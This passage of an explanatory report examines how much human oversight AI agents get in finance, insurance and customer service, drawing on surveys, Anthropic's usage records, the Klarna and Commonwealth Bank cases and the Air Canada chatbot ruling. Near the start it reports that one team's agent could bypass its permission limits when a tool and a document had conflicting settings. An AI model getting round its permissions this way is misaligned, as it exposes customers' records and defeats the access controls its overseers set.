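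The teams worried less about security than about correctness, partly because they had already restricted what the agents could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in a separate test environment. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when a tool and a document had conflicting settings. At a bank, such an agent could show a customer's records to the wrong employee even if all its answers were correct. In the survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

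Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied, without further training on their own data. Teams explained that a model they had trained themselves would need costly retraining whenever they moved to a new version.

### The finance, insurance and health cases

Pan and colleagues could identify the field of 69 agents, and 44% of these were in finance and banking. That figure is not the share run by banks, because an agent could belong to several fields, and the people who sorted the answers sometimes disagreed about whether a system belonged under finance or corporate services. An agent that processes invoices at a car manufacturer, for example, might be counted under finance. None of the interview cases is labeled as banking.

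In one interview case, which covers both insurance and health care, an agent helps nurses and other clinicians prepare requests for insurers to approve treatment and obtain that approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. It works through each stage by itself but can't change the order or the goal.

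A second model scores how confident the team can be in each answer. Answers with low scores go to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones in case the scoring model has missed errors.

This team also had trouble finding out whether its agent was right. A mistake in an insurance request may appear only later, as a financial loss or a delay in the patient's approval, whereas a coding agent's mistake often shows up within minutes, when the program fails a test. Because there was little public data, the team spent months collecting and labeling its own test data. Until it had that data, it could hardly have told a good agent from a mediocre one.

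The study's sample favors successful agents. The researchers started with teams they knew at large technology companies and found others through professional networks and events about agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Companies that forbid staff to discuss their systems could not take part, and the main results exclude agents that never got past a prototype. Four of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which helped fund the study, and their contacts may account for some of the finance agents.

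The answers are also old for this field. The researchers collected them between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Agents have since improved so much that a builder who allowed ten steps in 2025 might allow fifty now. Pan and colleagues expect the details to change and ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates, but they suggest that human involvement may remain a deliberate design choice even if models improve.

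### Approval and interruption in usage records

Software records show what users did, while builders' answers to questionnaires report what their teams intend to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, and nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on its models.

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, such as changing a file, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

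People who trust the agent enough to stop approving its actions also interrupt it more, because approval and interruption are partly substitutes. Suppose an agent plans 20 changes to a program and the sixth is wrong. A new user approves five, refuses the sixth and has no need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when the sixth change goes wrong. Both catch the error, but the new user makes six decisions and the experienced user makes one. In the terms used for the postponement agent, the new user is in the loop and the experienced user is on the loop.

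Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent, which is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, the user was correcting the agent or giving it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing technical information in about 3% of turns. When a user doesn't interrupt, the records also don't show whether they watched closely and saw nothing wrong or were away.

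Part of the difference between new and experienced users may come from which users stay. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run, while people who distrusted the agent may have left after a few sessions.

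The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew much longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The rise had been steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models are probably not the only cause. Users may have learned to trust the agent with bigger tasks that it could already do.

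Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence that supervision can fall as results improve. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff were also gaining experience and the product was changing, so it isn't possible to say how much of the drop in interventions came from improvements in the model.

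The agent also stopped on its own, more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or access and 11% were to request approval. A more capable agent might choose the approach without help, but it would still need someone to provide passwords and access.

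Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users asked for frequent approvals stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* highlights a 93% approval rate. That rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, since a careful user would also approve 93% of actions if the agent proposed the right action 93% of the time. Yan's experiment is better evidence of careless approval, because Yan knew which actions the user had not asked for.

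### From programmers to banks

Records from other companies' agents cover more kinds of work, but in less depth. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions had a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 67% of actions in complex tasks and 87% in the simplest ones. A bank's risk department would want closer oversight of complex tasks, but the pattern makes practical sense because nobody can approve each of several hundred steps.

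Claude produced these estimates by classifying each action from the text around it. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the result afterwards, so the true share with human review may be higher. An agent that edits the same file 200 times adds 200 actions to the count. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and finance made up no more than a few percent.

Two of the rarer uses resemble work in regulated firms. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records for users scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, on scales from 1 to 10. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The scores fit the idea that people allow agents less freedom where a mistake would hurt someone else, but two examples are too few to establish it.

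Programmers' habits in supervising agents may not carry over to bank employees who supervise changes to loans. A programmer usually understands the work, sees it happen and can restore the previous version of a file. A bank employee also has some time to undo a mistake, because the core system posts changes at night, but the changes affect other people's loans and the employee may have to explain them to an examiner. A bank might reasonably let its own developers use automatic approval while still requiring a person to approve postponements.

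### What UK financial firms let agents do

The best official evidence from regulated firms is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

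A firm could report several levels of autonomy. The right-hand column suggests a version of the postponement agent that might belong at each level.

| Level of autonomy | Share of firms | A matching postponement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | 80% | Recommends an answer, and an employee changes the due date |
| Acts within predefined rules | 46% | Changes the due date itself if the written policy allows it |
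| Conditional autonomy | 22% | Handles most requests itself but needs approval for borrowers already behind |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | Decides by itself whom to help and how, with little human involvement at the time |

The 2% is roughly two firms. The share of firms with some agent that acts without case-by-case approval is somewhere between 2% and perhaps half, because a firm whose agent moves due dates under a fixed policy, with no approver, could fall in the 46%. The categories describe firms, so they can't be used to work out what fraction of cases a person reviewed.

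No more than 9% of firms used agents to trade, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the next year. A bank that let its agent grant postponements would be in that group. By contrast, 16% already used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding.

Written policies were more common than checks on whether the systems worked. Although 94% of firms had policies, principles or standards for AI, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. An employee described as being on the loop can't do much without monitoring.

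Many firms also know little about the AI they buy. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from outside, compared with 77% for those they built themselves. For outside systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, and 54% found it difficult to apply model risk management to vendors' models. At these firms, improving the agent might not reduce supervision much until the vendor shares enough evidence for the firm to recognise the improvement.

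Whittaker notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that the survey was voluntary. Firms with more AI may have been more willing to answer. The firms reported on their own use of AI, and no examiner checked the 105 questionnaires against their systems. A firm that knows its regulator will read its answers has some reason to present itself as careful.

### Counting pilots and assistants as agents

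Other surveys give very different numbers. CIO Dive cites a report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That would be about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the UK. Both results can be right if the Alliance counted any agent that acts without asking first. Comparisons of banks' "autonomous agents" therefore depend on which definition each bank used.

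The meaning of "deployed" varies just as much. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) counts 52% of financial firms as adopting agentic AI, but this includes the 29% still running pilots, and only 23% had gone further. Adoption was 45% at traditional institutions and 57% at fintechs, which are newer, technology-based financial firms. The gap is consistent with old systems slowing banks down, though fintechs may also be more willing to take risks or to call their software agentic.

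Insurance Post's *Agentic AI vision fails to match reality for two-thirds of insurance firms* reports a survey in which 65% of insurers admitted a gap between their plans for agents and what they have. Across all the organisations surveyed, 69% said they used agents, but only 11% of their planned or existing uses had recently reached regular operation. The survey came from Camunda, which sells software for coordinating agents and so benefits if firms feel they are behind, but firms rarely have a motive to understate their own progress.

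Europe's insurance regulator, EIOPA, found a similar pattern with generative AI in general. Its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used the technology, but most were at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA (2026) reports that 64% of uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices or medical reports, and that insurers kept strong human oversight. According to the newsletter writer Lehtmets, 75% of customer-facing applications were still proofs of concept. The law firm RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey* describes a limited appetite for letting agents act freely, especially with customers.

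Banks show the same restraint in their most consequential work. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. These firms have ample money and engineers, so a lack of resources is unlikely to be the main reason. Regulators worry that several programs reacting to the same signals could amplify market swings, and making each program more accurate would not necessarily prevent that.

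When a bank says it uses agents, the claim is probably true but may refer to modest tools. For example, BBVA's assistants for lawyers and branch staff would count as decision support in the UK survey. A customer or investor would learn more by asking which records the agent can change without an employee's approval.

Health care has less evidence of this kind. The UK financial regulators have published a survey that separates AI by how much it does without approval, but no health regulator appears to have done the same. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance-approval agent, which is a useful example, but it comes from a single team and can't show what hospitals in general do.

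### Whether oversight is changing

The UK survey has run four times, which makes it the closest thing to an official series. The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*) and 86% in 2026. The regulators warn that different firms answered each time and that the questions changed, so some of the rise may not be real growth.

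The series doesn't measure autonomy consistently. In 2024, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents. A bank with 50 AI systems, one of them autonomous, would have counted as one autonomous use out of 50 in the first survey and as a whole firm in the second. Autonomy could therefore have doubled or halved between the surveys even though both figures are 2%.

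Changes in the mix of systems can mislead too. Wraight reports that firms rated 7% of their AI systems as highly important to the business in 2026, down from 16% in 2024. The number of highly important systems rose even though their share fell, so the total must have more than doubled, mostly through less important tools. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, so a change of policy at a few large banks could move the average for the whole industry.

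Anthropic's records cover the same measures over time, but only for some months and only for its own products. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The average of fewer than two sessions per person is enough to compare groups of users but not to follow how an individual's supervision changes.

### Whether the supervision was needed

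Surveys and usage records alone can't show whether the human work was worth doing. Suppose the hypothetical bank's approver refuses 20 of 1,000 postponements in a month. The approver may have caught every error, or may have missed 80 others. The 20 refusals might also include requests the agent had handled correctly. In every case, the bank would report a human in the loop when surveyed, and its log would show a 98% approval rate.

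To estimate how many errors the approver catches, the bank could have a senior employee check all 20 refusals and a random 200 of the 980 approvals without seeing the approver's decisions, much as the insurance team checks a sample of high-scoring answers. If all the refusals were right and four of the 200 approvals were wrong, the approver probably missed about 20 errors and caught about half of the total. If none of the 200 were wrong, the approver could still have missed up to about 15.

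The result would also help the bank decide what to change. If the agent made 40 errors and the approver caught half, the bank has reason to improve the review before considering removing it. If a later model makes only two errors in 1,000 cases and software could have blocked both, the approver is adding little protection.

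## Case reports from customer service

Two banks reported in 2026 that AI finished at least 80% of their customers' chats without an employee. In the best-known cases, however, companies reversed staffing decisions. Klarna hired people again after boasting about its AI assistant, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew job cuts that it had tied to a voice bot. Both companies kept using AI and have since expanded its use. Customers still seem to need a person when they are in distress, have an unusual problem, or dispute what the firm has told them.

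### Klarna's assistant and its return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In early 2024 it launched an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the announcement in FF News, reported that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time employees. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024).

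The 11 minutes can't all have been employees' working time. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, but 700 full-time employees work roughly 112,000 hours a month. Staff may have handled several chats at once, or customers may have spent much of the time waiting. The drop to two minutes is therefore better evidence of faster service than of labor saved. The assistant may also have received the easier chats, so equal satisfaction scores don't show that it was as good as a person at the same work.

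Klarna had shrunk from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000. In 2025 the company began hiring customer service staff again, which Finextra described as an acknowledgment that people often still want to talk to a human.

Klarna kept using the assistant, though. A Klarna spokesperson said it still handled two-thirds of inquiries, according to 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*, and one aim of the hiring was to replace thousands of outsourced workers. Siemiatkowski disputed that the project had failed and said AI was getting more customer service work, as the headline of OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* indicates. So the common account that Klarna replaced its staff with a bot and then had to rehire them is at best incomplete.

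By early 2026 Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time employees, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. That is about a fifth more than in 2024, but Klarna's growth could explain the increase even if the assistant's share of the work didn't change. Siemiatkowski planned to use people for VIP service and leave easy questions to AI. Klarna has also tried recruiting its own customers as service staff who log in when demand rises.

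### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, launched a generative AI chatbot in November 2024. That month, Commonwealth Bank (2024) said AI messaging in its app had helped cut call centre waits by 40% over the previous financial year, which ended before the new chatbot launched.

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) put a voice bot on its enquiries line. Reuters (2025) reported in late July that the bank had confirmed 45 job cuts as part of a shift towards AI. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union counted 90 cuts in all, including some online chat jobs (*CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*).

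Staff told the union that calls were in fact rising. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose its call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

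The bank and the union could both be right about the calls, since a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises for other reasons. Microsoft, which supplies the bank's current contact centre system, says the centre handles about 50,000 calls a day. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is less than 1% of the weekly volume, so a small rise in demand would cancel it out.

Even without a rise in calls, 45 job cuts seem too many. Information Age puts the contact centre's staff at 2,400. If they answered all of the calls, each would take roughly 100 to 150 a week, so 2,000 calls a week would occupy 14 to 19 people. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates and some staff answer messages instead of calls. The bank admitted a mistake in planning its staff, but it did not say that the bot had given customers wrong answers.

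### An 86% share in 2026

*CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the bank then replaced a patchwork of older systems with a single platform. Microsoft sent engineers to work with the bank's own in Sydney, and together they moved nearly 700 topics from the old chatbot. A central AI agent now works out what a customer wants and chooses who or what should respond. It sends simple questions to a conversational bot and fraud disputes through a fixed sequence of steps. If a customer's language suggests they are vulnerable, it passes the conversation and a summary to an employee.

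Microsoft reported that the platform resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 without the customer leaving that channel. Commonwealth Bank (2026) told investors in August that virtual messaging handled 86% of conversations "end to end". If both figures use the same definition, the bank's automated share stayed around 85% for at least three months, a year after it reversed the job cuts.

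Both figures exclude phone calls. The platform handles more than two million conversations a month across voice and messaging. If that total includes the 50,000 daily calls, about 1.5 million of the conversations are calls and perhaps 500,000 are messages. In that case, 86% of messages would be about 430,000 conversations, or roughly a fifth of the total. The voice bot may also complete some calls, so the overall automated share is probably higher than a fifth, but it could be far below 86%.

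The Australia Today's *Major Aussie bank cuts 300 jobs after $5bn profit* reported that Commonwealth Bank moved to cut about 300 more jobs in February 2026, most significantly in technology. In November the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of parliamentary questions over AI and offshore job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). But Commonwealth Bank told investors that it had also spent more on "enhanced frontline capacity", so its costs don't show that it is simply replacing service staff.

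Lunar, an app-based Nordic bank, reports a similar share. Its technology chief told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, that 80% of customer sessions end without escalation to a person. Of those, 70% get the top satisfaction rating, a higher proportion than when people answered everything. But people then also handled the hardest cases, which are more likely to leave customers unhappy. Lunar's figures come from a single date, so they don't show whether the share has lasted.

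### The Air Canada ruling

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the same website which stated that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the request.

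British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers do not have to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

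The small claims ruling in Moffatt's case does not bind higher courts, and it covers only what a firm tells its customers. Banks and brokers have duties to supervise their software under other rules. But the ruling's reasoning gives any firm a motive to check its bot's answers against its policies. A firm that took reasonable care might still avoid liability, since Moffatt had to prove negligence and not just a wrong answer.

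Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place on 11 November 2022, almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot was probably an older kind of system. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often a current AI agent would make such a mistake, but it illustrates the work that can follow one. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for months, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and another employee represented Air Canada before the tribunal.

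### When containment rises and fewer problems get solved

Many companies would have counted Moffatt's chat as a success in their statistics. The customer asked a question, got an answer and left without involving a human agent. Companies call this containment and usually report it as the share of contacts that end this way. Resolution, the share of contacts in which the company solves the customer's problem, is much harder to measure because the company has to find out what happened afterwards.

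Suppose the hypothetical bank receives 10,000 messages a month. To save money, it hides the button for reaching an employee and tells the agent to offer three more answers before escalating.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that end without a person | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Problems the agent solves | 5,400 | 5,900 |
| Messages that reach a person | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Problems people solve | 3,800 | 1,900 |
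| Containment | 60% | 80% |
| Resolution | 92% | 78% |

The agent solves 500 more problems than before, and the bank needs half as much employee time. But the number of customers with an unsolved problem rises from 800 to 2,200. One of these customers asks about a mistaken late fee, receives a polite explanation of how late fees work, and gives up. The fee stays on the loan, and the conversation counts as contained.

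Repeat contacts can reveal some of these failures. If half of the customers with unsolved problems write again, the bank gets 1,100 extra messages instead of 400. But the agent may also handle those messages without passing them to a human, which would raise the containment rate. The bank will also miss customers who phone instead, unless it matches its phone and message records. A fall in repeat inquiries, such as Klarna's 25%, is stronger evidence that problems are being solved than a high share of chats handled by the agent, although customers who give up would also reduce repeat inquiries.

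Complaints are slower and rarer. The tribunal ruled on Moffatt's claim 15 months after the chat, and most people would not go to a tribunal over C$650. A bank that waited for complaints could run a faulty agent for a year before noticing a pattern.

For some requests, the bank can check the result directly. If a customer asked for a postponement and the policy allowed it, the due date in the ledger should have changed. For other requests, an employee could contact 200 randomly chosen customers a week later and ask whether the problem is gone. The sample should include people who left halfway through the chat, because they are the least likely to fill in a satisfaction survey. CX Today similarly argues from Klarna's experience that a customer service plan must aim for more than higher containment or shorter conversations.

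### The harder cases that remain for people

Even an agent that solves problems changes the work of the remaining staff. It tends to take the simple contacts first, so an employee's average contact gets harder. In the next example, a simple contact takes an employee 4 minutes, an ordinary one 10 and a hard one 30. An employee costs the bank $50 an hour, and the agent solves every contact it keeps.

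| Contacts that people handle | No agent | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 600 | 60 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 300 | 150 | 60 |
| Hard | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 142 |
| Hours of work | 140 | 74 | 46 |
| Average minutes per contact | 8.4 | 14.8 | 19.4 |
| Cost per contact | $7.00 | $12.33 | $16.13 |
| Total labor cost | $7,000 | $3,700 | $2,290 |

The better agent reduces the number of contacts people handle by 86%, but their hours by only 67%. If the bank cut its staff by 86%, the remaining employees would have more than twice as much work as they could do. The rising cost per contact doesn't mean employees have become less efficient. A manager who still judged them by call length might push them to rush the customers who need the most time.

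AI can shorten the hard cases too. Commonwealth Bank's employees get an automatic summary of the conversation and suggested answers. If this help cut a hard case from 30 minutes to 24, the hours in the last column would fall from 46 to about 39. Some of the remaining time would be difficult to shorten, such as the time spent listening to a customer who has just lost a job.

New employees also lose their easiest practice. Someone who joins the loan department would once have handled a hundred routine postponements before a manager gave them a disputed one. When the agent handles the routine requests, the bank has to train people on past cases or leave some simple contacts to beginners. It may also need to hire more experienced people and pay them more, which would raise the cost per contact above the amounts in the table.

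Demand for human help can also rise suddenly. Commonwealth Bank set up 147,000 payment arrangements for customers in difficulty in the year to June 2026, about 400 a day, and the number of home loan customers in hardship rose in the last six months. These customers are among the most likely to need a person, and a recession would send many more to the bank at once. A bank could meet such peaks as Klarna does, with staff who log in when demand rises, but it would find this harder because it has to train people before it lets them change a loan.

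### Rights to reach a person

Two new EU laws give customers the right to ask for a person even if the firm's AI agent works well. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services bought at a distance, for example online. Since June 2026, member states have had to ensure that customers using an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for a person before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Directive 2023/2225, on consumer credit, has applied since November 2026. It lets loan applicants ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay.

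Spain went further with Law 10/2025 on customer service, which lets callers to large companies ask for a person and bars those companies from relying on automated answers alone. The law took effect in December 2025 and gives companies a year to adapt. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a US-based employee on request.

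Better AI can make a customer's right to speak to a person cheaper for firms, because fewer customers will ask for one if the agent solves more problems. Firms still need enough trained staff for those who do, including on their busiest days. As with human review under the GDPR, these employees also need the authority to change the result, for example by cancelling a mistaken late fee.

### Hasty cuts or a lasting need

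The timing suggests that Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts because it had made them too hastily. It announced the cuts less than two months after its voice bot went live, based on a reduction in calls that was tiny compared with the total. A year later it was reporting 86% containment in messaging, so the reversal doesn't show that AI was unable to do much of the work. But the voice bot answered phone calls and the 86% applies to messages, so the later success doesn't prove that the original cuts were merely early.

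Klarna's case offers more support for a lasting need for human agents, since the company resumed hiring while its assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. If some customers want a person even when the assistant is right, a more accurate assistant won't satisfy them. But Klarna built the assistant on models from early 2024, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Some of those customers may have wanted a person because the assistant had failed them before. Lunar's ratings suggest that many people are content with AI when it solves their problem.

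Public reports are a poor guide to how common either outcome is, because firms publicise their successes and the press covers reversals. Klarna's first figures came from its own announcement, and Commonwealth Bank's came from an investor briefing and an article by its supplier. News outlets in several countries covered the bank's reversal of 45 job cuts, though the cuts affected less than 2% of its contact centre staff. A firm whose agent has handled 40% of contacts for two years without an announcement or a scandal would probably not appear in public reports.

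Weaker models and hasty cuts seem to explain most of what went wrong in these cases. There is still a lasting need for human staff, though it is narrower than the headlines about reversals suggest. For example, Commonwealth Bank chose to send vulnerable customers to people when it designed its new platform, at a time when it was expanding automation and no failure had forced it to cut back.
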